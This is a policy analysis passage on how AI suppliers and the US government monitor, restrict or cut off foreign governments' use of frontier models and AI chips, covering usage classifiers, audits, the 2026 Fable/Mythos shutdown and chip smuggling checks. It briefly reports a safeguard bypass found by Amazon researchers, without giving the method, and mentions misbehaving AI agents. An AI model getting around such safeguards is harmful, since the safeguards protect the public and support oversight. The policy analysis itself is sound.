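A classifier works from the same text as a human reader, so it can't resolve the gateway case either. It will also raise many false alarms if misuse is rare. Suppose a cyber agency runs 100,000 sessions in a year, of which 100 are misuse. A classifier that catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 2% of the legitimate sessions would produce 90 correct flags and 1,998 false ones. Only about 4% of the flagged sessions would be misuse, so somebody with more information would have to examine them.

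OpenAI and Anthropic differ on who that should be. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related requests while the customer controls the content or the key that decrypts it. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI can act on the alert, and the customer can share more information if it wants to appeal.

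Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that sends the alerts to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, without requiring review by Anthropic employees. This makes sense for a bank, because the likely culprit is a thief with stolen credentials or a misbehaving AI agent, and the bank wants to stop them as much as Anthropic does. But when an agency's leaders have ordered the misuse, the alert goes to the people responsible. So a company supplying a partner government needs at least the limited signal that OpenAI receives.

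OpenAI has also reserved the stronger power to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then let staff review flagged content. A government may refuse to sign terms that include this power.

### Classified and isolated systems

A classifier can still run on an isolated network, but the supplier can't see its results unless the customer releases them. Anthropic, for example, could not read the risk scores from the US military's version of Claude. The supplier also can't see what the classifier misses, so it has little basis for making improvements.

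OpenAI says it avoided this problem in its agreement with the US military. It offers its models only through the cloud, runs its own classifiers and keeps cleared OpenAI staff involved. *Our agreement with the Department of War* argues that these measures make the company's limits more enforceable than those in Anthropic's original contract. OpenAI also says the arrangement will let it "independently verify" that the military does not cross its red lines.

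Running its own classifiers gives OpenAI more information about how the government uses its system than Anthropic had. But OpenAI made these claims while defending a controversial contract, and outsiders can't check them. The arrangement would also be harder to repeat abroad. American staff can get clearances to work on a US military system, but a foreign intelligence service would have to clear citizens of another country.

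Intelligence services have good reasons to refuse to let a supplier log their queries, even if they are obeying every condition. The log could reveal whom an agency suspects and what it has failed to discover, and the supplier's own government might try to obtain it. Courts can also order suppliers to keep or hand over data. In 2022 Israel's justice ministry warned that lawsuits abroad could force cloud companies to hand over Israeli data, according to +972 Magazine. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, because The New York Times was suing it for copyright infringement.

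### Audits and shared custody

An audit right could let the supplier see records that a prompt log doesn't contain, such as the analyst's orders or the warrant behind a search. But the partner's secrecy laws may forbid showing those records to a foreign company, so several compromises would limit what the supplier sees.

The approach that is furthest along leaves the logs with the customer while the supplier's software scans them. Anthropic designed its version with more than 100 customers, some of them in the public sector, and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. The customers it names are mostly banks, payment companies and technology firms, and none is an intelligence agency. Summary reporting, in which the supplier receives only the type and severity of each alert, is also moving into use. OpenAI was testing it with early customers in August 2026 and listed it as an option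 in its documentation by November. When DeepLearning.AI compared the two schemes, neither company had published an independent audit or explained how its software would read data that its staff could not.

Giving the logs to a neutral third party would suit governments better, but the closest precedent, Covington's review for Microsoft, falls well short of that. Microsoft chose the firm, which examined only Microsoft's records. A cloud company could hold the logs, but it would usually be selling services to the same ministry, and Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its archive to one of Microsoft's competitors.

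Joint audits have a partial precedent in arms transfers, where American officials and the partner's staff count missiles together. For AI, they seem to exist only as proposals. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways outsiders can verify and audit, a broader aim than checking one government's promise. A partner might most easily accept audits by its own intelligence inspector or parliamentary committee, which may already be allowed to see secrets. The supplier would then depend on that body's independence from the government.

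A joint team could read a random sample of the log rather than all of it. If 1% of all sessions broke the conditions, a sample of 300 would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one that did. If one session in 10,000 broke them, the chance would be about 3%. Sampling could therefore expose a policy of misuse but would usually miss a single officer spying on a rival. Both figures hold only if the team recognises a breach when it sees one, so it would have to read the agency's orders alongside the log.

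## Cutting off access to a hosted service or model

The United States cut off Ukraine's access to a hosted service in March 2025 and, on a much larger scale, users' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. There is no public evidence in either case that a partner government had broken a promise.

### Ukraine's satellite images

Ukraine got some of its satellite images through Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery, an online portal for pictures that the US government buys from commercial companies. Seyler (2025) reported for ABC News that Ukrainian forces lost access on 6 March. President Trump had paused intelligence sharing and military aid, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for the portal, said it was acting on his administration's directive. The agency did not mention any misuse of the images in its statement.

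The portal serves more than 55 partner nations, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine's access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025). Maxar, which hosts it, said the government had decided to suspend only the Ukrainian accounts. Reports conflict on whether Ukraine could still buy images elsewhere. Industry sources told Breaking Defense that it could buy directly from commercial companies, at least for now. Euromaidan Press' *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025) states that the State Department had barred American companies from supplying satellite data to Ukraine, including to private users.

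Users began to regain access on 12 March, the day after talks in Saudi Arabia ended the pause in aid. The pause was reportedly meant to push Ukraine into negotiations, and it may have done so. But Ukraine had lost weapons and other intelligence at the same time, so we can't tell how much losing the images contributed.

### The Fable and Mythos shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to help defenders fix their software before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, each of which would have to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The same day, the White House issued an executive order setting up a voluntary process for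 the government to examine advanced models before release.

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5, a version of the same model with much stronger safeguards, to the public. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June it received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Department, which tells one company that it needs a licence for exports it could otherwise make without one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the directive as covering use of either model by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign-national staff. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

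Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American users, to whom the directive did not apply. Its other models kept working. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown in Fortune that night.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* describes a second letter, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent on 26 June. The letter allowed organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved organisations as American. The controls on Fable 5 remained in place.

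Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. According to a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick could bring the controls back if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

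Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July, after 19 days. Foreign organisations had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company was still coordinating with the government on access for its international Glasswing partners, even though the licence requirement had ended.

### Is remote access an export?

The Commerce Department relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

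Mayer Brown considers both steps in the department's reasoning new. First, the letter seemed to treat a model itself as controlled technology, but even the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had covered only model weights. Second, it treated use of a model over the internet as an export. The department had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology.

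A reasonable argument for the new position is that a foreign intelligence service trying to break into a network needs the model's answers, not its weights, so keeping the weights in America offers little protection if the service can send prompts from abroad. But Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it. The bill isn't proof, because Congress sometimes legislates just to remove a doubt. The letter's worldwide scope is harder to defend, because the rule on military intelligence names particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person.

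If remote access counts as an export, the United States can require a licence before a foreign ministry uses an American model and can attach end-use conditions to that licence. If it doesn't, the US government must rely mainly on the company's contract and willingness to cooperate.

In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked the court to set the directive aside, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. The government withdrew the controls 18 days after imposing them, which allowed it to argue that the court had nothing left to decide. A short shut-off can easily end before a judge has considered whether it was lawful.

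In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process required for controls on emerging technology. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and what criteria Anthropic would have to meet to get the controls lifted.

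### Why the government acted

The public accounts of what triggered the letter differ. Anthropic says Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and that its own tests of the report found several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. According to Axios, the administration says Amazon raised a concern and Anthropic did not respond seriously. Anthropic had an incentive to play down the problem, but its claim about weaker models is specific enough for others to test.

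A second account concerns SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, which was added to Glasswing in June. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, citing Wired, reports that days before the general shutdown, the White House ordered Anthropic to revoke the company's access over alleged ties to China. The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* relays a Washington Post report that Anthropic had submitted 111 organisations for government approval, then added 50 more without promptly telling officials. The White House reportedly found a Korean operator among the 50. South Korea's three main operators denied any connection with the ban.

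In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman mentions a third theory, that the letter was another step in the administration's dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude.

The Amazon and SK Telecom accounts are compatible. Wired's sources, quoted in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*, suggest that the second concern added to the first. Together, the two concerns would explain why the letter excluded only foreigners and why it also covered Fable 5, which anyone could use. A weak safeguard is a poor reason to exclude only foreigners, because it is just as dangerous in the hands of an American criminal. Concern about a Korean company explains the focus on foreigners but not the inclusion of Fable 5. It is also possible that officials wanted to stop everyone and used export law because it was the quickest tool they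 had.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The institute had tested leading models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request also applied to Claude Opus 5.5 and two new OpenAI models.

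The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". But Anthropic said the institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's June release. Either American testers had finished first in that case, or the policy was newer than the official implied. The request may also have affected more than safety research, since British intelligence agencies reportedly got access to Mythos through the institute.

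On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. American developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately commented.

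The White House did not need an export control letter this time, because Anthropic appears to have agreed to a request. Three months earlier, the company had seen what the government could do if it insisted. The institute's access was voluntary, so it had no obvious legal claim to the models.

### A framework that allies can't read

The executive order of 2 June called for a framework under which developers would give the US government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials completed the framework in August but did not publish it. Axios reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either term.

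It is unclear which "trusted partners" can get early access and whether any foreign government qualifies. When Axios asked allies about this for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the EU declined to comment and the British government did not respond. The framework's text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 13 October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

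The government also appears to influence which customers get access. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, citing CNBC, reports that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now need government approval. The White House says participation is voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree. If the report is correct, access for a partner such as Ukraine, to which OpenAI offered Daybreak in September, may depend on government approval under rules the partner cannot read.

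Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the system is voluntary in name only, even though the order explicitly said it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Its best evidence is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the model to a small group at the government's request, and it widened access only after officials agreed in July.

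### Stopping access and punishing a breach

| Case | Who lost access | Reported reason | Reported breach by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, March 2025 | One government, on one portal | Pressure to negotiate | None |
| Unit 8200, September 2025 | An Israeli military unit, for some Microsoft services | Mass surveillance | Yes, and Microsoft found support for part of the report |
| SK Telecom, June 2026 | One company | Alleged ties to China | None |
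| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | All users | Weak safeguards, foreign access or both | None |
| AI Security Institute, September 2026 | One foreign agency, for new models | The US wanted to test first | None |

Only Microsoft's decision, made in response to evidence of misuse, resembles enforcing an end-use condition. In the other cases, the United States quickly cut off access but did not publicly accuse the user of misusing it. These cases are good evidence that a host can impose a penalty, but they don't show whether anyone would detect misuse by a partner government or be willing to find it in breach.

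The June letter did change Anthropic's behaviour. The company made commitments to the government, and Lutnick kept the power to restore the controls if it broke them. But Anthropic is an American company that was losing the use of its newest product, and it could not move to another jurisdiction in two weeks. Washington also depends less on any one AI company than it did on Egypt during the war in Gaza, when it waived the conditions on Egyptian aid.

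The SK Telecom case is the closest of the American actions to enforcement, because it involved an objection to a particular user. If the Washington Post's account is right, though, the complaint was that Anthropic had shared Mythos without proper notice. SK Telecom lost access over its alleged connections, and nothing in the reports suggests that it misused the model or passed it on.

### What allies may do next

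The June shutdown cut allies off from tools they were using for cyber defence. Some European lawmakers called America's power to withdraw models a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. The subject was still sensitive when NATO leaders met in July. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European allies were demanding access to American models while building their own defence AI.

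Froman says other countries must choose between models they could lose at any time and domestic or open models, largely Chinese, that are slightly less advanced and carry other risks. War on the Rocks argues that each unpredictable pause could push governments towards Chinese suppliers. If a government switched to a Chinese open-weight model, the United States could no longer cut off its access or attach conditions to it.

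Many countries were already looking for alternatives. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points to Singapore's national AI programme, which builds on the Chinese model Qwen; a British industry group that plans a "fully sovereign" advanced model; and Latam-GPT, a Latin American project. RUSI's claim that the shutdown encouraged such efforts is plausible, but the shutdown cannot have started all of them, because Latam-GPT was announced in February 2026, four months earlier. A country that trains its own model on American chips also still depends on the United States.

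A short outage may not be enough to make a government switch to an open-weight model. Suppose a hosted model is worth $20 million a year more to a ministry than the best open-weight model it could run itself. Losing the hosted model for 19 days would cost the ministry about 5% of that, or $1 million. But suppose the ministry uses the model to defend the power grid, and losing it during a major attack would cost $300 million. If there is a 10% chance of this each year, the expected cost is $30 million a year, which is more than the hosted model's advantage. The ministry would probably do best to use the hosted model and keep an open-weight one ready as a backup.

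That backup would weaken the supplier's ability to enforce its conditions. In the introduction's example, a partner gained $10 million from a breach and had a 51.2% chance of losing access worth $100 million. If a backup reduced that loss to $15 million, the expected penalty would be $7.7 million, less than the partner's gain from the breach.

Shut-offs unrelated to conduct also make good behaviour less valuable. Suppose the partner in the original example thinks it has a one in five chance of losing access whatever it does. A breach then risks only the 80% chance that it would have kept access, so the expected cost of a breach falls from $51.2 million to about $41 million. The threat of a shut-off would not deter a partner that was certain to lose access anyway.

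The shutdown may have made American threats more believable by showing that the United States can cut off a widely used model. This helps enforcement only if partners know which uses would bring a penalty. They can learn that from a clear list of forbidden uses, but not from a framework they can't read.

### Narrower shut-offs

The letter of 12 June required Anthropic to separate people by nationality, which it could not do at short notice. The letter of 26 June named organisations, which are much easier to separate because a supplier normally knows which organisation holds a government or business account. Maxar likewise suspended Ukraine's accounts on the shared portal. An AI supplier could suspend a single agency in the same way if each agency of a partner government had its own account.

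A supplier can also restrict a particular capability instead of cutting off a customer. In response to Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When a classifier blocks a Fable 5 user's request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also flags more harmless programming work, which is a real drawback but a much smaller one than losing the model altogether.

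The best argument for a broad shutdown is that it is fast. Anthropic and the government needed more than two weeks to agree on a remedy. Without a shutdown, attackers could have spent that time using any dangerous capability the bypass had exposed. Anthropic maintains that other models could do the same things, but officials may not have been able to check this on the first evening.

An emergency power to cut off all access could have a short time limit, such as 72 hours, after which the government would have to narrow the order or give written reasons for extending it. The Center for American Progress accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, and wants Congress to add mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process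 set out in statute.

An agreement with a partner government should treat emergency stops and penalties for misuse separately. In an emergency, the supplier could suspend a model at once, but it would offer a safer model in the meantime and restore access once it had fixed the problem. A penalty would require evidence that this partner had broken a condition, and it would apply to the agency responsible. The supplier should tell the partner which measure it is using, because otherwise the partner won't know whether it needs to change its behaviour.

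## Diversion to unauthorised users

A supplier can shut off a user it knows about, but diversion gives the capability to someone the supplier never approved and may not know exists. The recipient may pass the item on, an intermediary may lie about who is buying it, or somebody may capture, steal or copy it. How the diversion happened affects what the supplier can fairly do next. A government that gave its tanks to a militia has broken a promise, but one that lost them in battle may only have guarded them badly.

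### American tanks in Iraq

The United States supplied Abrams tanks to the Iraqi government. In February 2016, a militia closely linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards appeared in Iraq with one of them, according to Long War Journal's *US Inspector General acknowledges Iran-backed militias obtained Abrams tanks* (2018). Fighters from another militia, the Badr Organization, posed for pictures with one.

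US officials acknowledged the problem in a Pentagon inspector general's report in February 2018. Kurdistan 24's *US report confirms nine Abrams tanks ended up with Iranian-backed militias* quotes the report as saying that up to nine Abrams tanks had "fallen into the hands" of Iranian-backed militias. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by Air Force Times (2018) said the department itself had not given the militias any equipment.

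It isn't clear how each tank reached the militias. Middle East Eye's *US arms firm 'quits Iraq' over use of Abrams tanks* mentions accusations that the army had given at least one to a militia brigade. Others may have changed hands in the fighting. The militias belonged to the Popular Mobilization Forces, which the Iraqi government had authorised and relied on to retake cities from the Islamic State, so an Iraqi commander might have seen lending them a tank as helping an ally.

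The State Department pressed Iraq to make returning the equipment a priority. General Dynamics, the manufacturer, may have applied more pressure. A Baghdad news agency cited by Middle East Eye reported that the company stopped maintaining Iraq's tanks in December 2017 because Iraq had broken an agreement that only its army would use them. The Daily Beast pointed out that Washington could end support for the scores of Abrams in Iraq's armoured divisions. Such a threat is credible because a tank soon stops working without parts and technicians. But carrying it out would also have weakened the army that the United States was arming against the Islamic State, and punished every tank crew for the loss of nine vehicles.

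### How many AI chips reach China

The tanks were easy to see, and outsiders had spotted at least one of them two years before the official report. AI chips are much easier to hide. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China, so smugglers usually buy them through a company in another country and conceal the chips' destination. A partner government may not know about this, even when the company is on its territory.

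Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures smuggling in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Indictments and press investigations contain evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that the total, including undetected smuggling, was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total computing power.

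These figures suggest that outsiders have found evidence of about 45% of the smuggling if the median is right, and less than a fifth if the true total is 1.6 million. The chance of catching a smuggler in time to stop a shipment is probably lower than either share, because much of the evidence emerged after the chips had gone.

An earlier estimate rested on thin data. CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Listings that gave a quantity averaged about 1,200 chips for whole servers and 400 for separate cards. The listings implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers could have exaggerated their stock, and different sellers could have advertised the same chips. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred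 thousand chips were smuggled in 2024.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. One would expect this $3.2 billion gap if exporters hid the destination from Malaysian customs but importers declared the goods normally in China. Countries sometimes record the same goods differently for innocent reasons, so the gap alone doesn't prove smuggling, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

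### Megaspeed

US prosecutors unsealed an indictment on 8 December 2026. It accuses Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, of conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026). Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that Shao allegedly acted on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Prosecutors also charged two associates, according to Verilumia's *U.S. indictment alleges $2.5 billion Nvidia diversion to China* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

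*‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. It says it did so voluntarily, because the department had neither blacklisted Megaspeed nor sent Nvidia an is-informed letter requiring a licence. Members of both parties in Congress are now asking whether the government ever told Nvidia what it knew about Megaspeed.

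Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House members on 1 December that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips. By the end of an 11-hour interview, Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators two days later that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huang maintains that Nvidia followed the law.

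House Republicans said Huang either didn't know or couldn't remember what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed. A seller that has asked few questions can more easily deny knowing about a diversion, as with exporters of surveillance tools under the EU's rules. An early is-informed letter would have removed that defence. It would also have been easy for the government to send, because it requires a licence for future sales and doesn't accuse anyone of a crime. Investigators might still have chosen not to send one, to avoid alerting the people they suspected.

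### The AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf

The United States wrote its most detailed conditions for AI chips into the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule let 18 close partners import chips fairly freely and limited the total imports of most other countries (BIS, 2025). A company that wanted a large data centre outside those 18 partners could apply to become a "validated end user", meaning a buyer approved in advance.

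The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were outside the favoured group. A company based in either country would have needed both approval for that country and an arrangement between its government and the United States. The company could then have built up chips equivalent to about 40,000 H100s in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. An American cloud company such as Microsoft could also have built data centres in the Gulf, but with no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside the favoured group.

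In return, a validated end user accepted conditions of all the kinds found in arms agreements.

| Condition | What the company had to do |
|---|---|
| Transfer | Send no advanced chips to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries without permission |
| Security | Vet staff, guard against tampering, monitor the perimeter around the clock and pass a yearly assessment by an accredited outside firm |
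| Purpose | Ensure that the chips did not support human rights abuses, including censorship and unlawful surveillance |
| Reporting | Count the chips at each site twice a year, explain any losses or resales, and keep records for five years |
| Inspection | Let US officials review its records and sites |

Companies outside the favoured group also had to list their current customers and explain how they would show that the chips had not left the country. They had to report any theft or loss in transit within 30 days.

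The transfer and reporting terms are specific enough for an inspector to find a breach. The purpose condition is much weaker because the rule made the company responsible for preventing "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance" without setting out how anyone would detect such surveillance.

A company that broke the rules could have lost its approval in one country or worldwide. Any company could also have lost its approval if either government ended their arrangement. This would have given the partner government a reason to supervise its companies, but a company that had kept every promise could have lost its supply over a diplomatic quarrel.

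The Trump administration rescinded the rule in 2025, so its reporting system was never properly tested. In January 2026 the Commerce Department used some of the same ideas in a more unusual case, when it began to consider licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. According to Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the licences restrict resale and require the seller to identify downstream users. Tang and Tran doubt that the United States could audit these conditions inside China, where shell companies can conceal the real user and civilian and military work are hard to separate. The same conditions would be easier to check in a Gulf state that admitted inspectors.

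The UAE and Qatar have since joined a looser arrangement. On 15 November 2026 they signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Singapore and six other countries, as part of Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. The declaration aims to combat unauthorised transfer and misuse of technology (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). It proposes a working group on technology security but leaves open how the governments will carry out their commitments (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain*, 2026). It imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). The declaration may help officials share warnings about suspicious buyers, but it seems to give suppliers no condition to enforce.

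### Screening the buyer

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, sets out checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. The first checks would take place before the sale. The exporter would search company filings and other public records for hidden owners and links to blacklisted firms, and compare the buyer's declared use with its actual business. For example, it should ask why a furniture importer is ordering a thousand servers to train language models.

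This can stop a sale to a front company, but new front companies are cheap. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* found that the Diffusion Rule let a single firm outside the favoured group of countries buy up to 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a licence. These orders did not count towards a country's limit. Setting up a shell company can cost a few thousand dollars, so a smuggler with ten of them could have ordered 17,000 chips. The paper proposed cutting the per-firm limit to 200 unless the chips had approved security features. The smuggler would then have needed 85 companies, which would be more expensive and easier to notice.

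Screening of the kind Blue Lantern does on arms buyers is less useful when the buyer is a partner government's ministry, because almost any use of AI fits a ministry's work.

### Counting the chips

After delivery, inspectors can visit the data centre and compare serial numbers with the supplier's list, as American officials do with missiles. IAPS considers these visits effective but expensive, and would reserve them for risky exports. The Commerce Department's export bureau has a small budget and outdated technology. For 2027, the administration has requested $450 million for the bureau, which IAPS thinks would help but not be enough. Accredited private auditors could do some of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

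Inspectors can detect large-scale diversion, the kind that matters most, by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a data centre should hold 10,000 chips and its operator has secretly sold 500. An inspector who asks to see 60 chips chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the operator has sold only 20, the chance is about 11%. This method works provided the inspector chooses the chips and the operator can't alter the list.

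Video inspections cost less. An auditor directs someone at the site to walk through the building with a camera and show particular racks. IAPS warns that an operator could stage the scene or use AI to fake the footage. The auditor can make this harder by choosing the racks during the call, but a visit is still more reliable.

### Checking location from a distance

A trusted server can also estimate where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. That rules out China, which is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore at its nearest point. An operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal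 travel faster than light.

The chip must also authenticate itself, or a nearby computer could respond in its place. Advanced chips already have security features that can do this, and Rebuilding.tech argues that perhaps only a hostile state could defeat them on thousands of chips. Disconnecting the chips is much easier. A chip that doesn't respond hasn't necessarily been smuggled, but investigators would know to look for it.

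Tang and Tran describe early versions of the method as accurate only to within a few hundred miles, which is enough to tell Singapore from China but not to monitor a data centre in Hanoi, less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. It also can't track chips that are switched off in a warehouse or on a ship. The State Department has proposed a system for verifying cargo shipments, starting in Panama, that might help track these chips. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had received the contract.

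IAPS suggests combining these checks. Timing could monitor all the chips cheaply, and an odd result could trigger a video inspection or a visit.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer screening | Hidden owners and implausible orders | Anything the buyer does after delivery |
| On-site count | Missing or substituted chips | Chips that leave after the visit |
| Video inspection | The same, at lower cost | Staged or faked scenes |
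| Reply timing | Working chips far from their approved location, and chips that have gone silent | Short moves, and chips in transit or storage |

### Following up

None of these checks enforces anything by itself. IAPS recommends a follow-up investigation whenever there is reason to suspect a violation, and action against the offender if the violation is confirmed. The American arms record suggests that the system is most likely to fail at this follow-up stage, since the State Department recorded a clear finding in only a fifth of its suspected cases.

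Investigating suspected chip diversion should be easier than investigating weapons misuse, because an innocent operator can usually show an inspector the chips. A contract could therefore treat a chip that stops reporting as missing unless the operator presents it for inspection within, say, 14 days. It could also stop further deliveries until the operator accounts for every chip. The supplier would need to allow for power cuts and network faults.

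The investigator should then trace the sale through invoices, shipping records and payments. If a reseller lied about the buyer, the supplier can drop that reseller without punishing the partner government. If the ministry moved the chips itself, the supplier has grounds to act against the ministry. Recovering chips from China is probably unrealistic in either case.

### The right place and the wrong user

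A foreign developer can use chips without smuggling them by renting computing time in a data centre abroad, and the chips will pass every location check and inventory. In his opening remarks at the Senate hearing with Huang, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Tang and Tran call cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the hardware.

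To detect diversion, the supplier has to know who the data centre's customers are. The H200 licences require sellers to disclose prospective remote users and prohibit access by others. Billing records would reveal a customer running a very large job, but if the customer splits the job across ten clusters under ten names, each part may look ordinary. Members of a working group convened by Tang and Tran's institute thought the reporting threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch this. A lower threshold would also cover more universities and startups that are doing nothing wrong.

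A location signal also can't show whether a ministry is using its chips to analyse hospital scans or to search phone records for dissidents. To find out, an inspector would need information about the jobs, such as the software, the data or the pattern of activity on the chips. The ministry would consider some of that secret, and even with a detailed activity pattern the inspector might not be able to tell two uses of the same model apart.

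Nvidia has developed software that can report which country some of its newest chips are in. The company says the software can't disable a chip, so a supplier that learned of a diversion this way would still have to rely on investigators and on refusing further sales.

### The bills in Congress

In early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring some of these checks. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that Scott had backed adding a set of chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach them. None of the chip bills had become law by 4 December.

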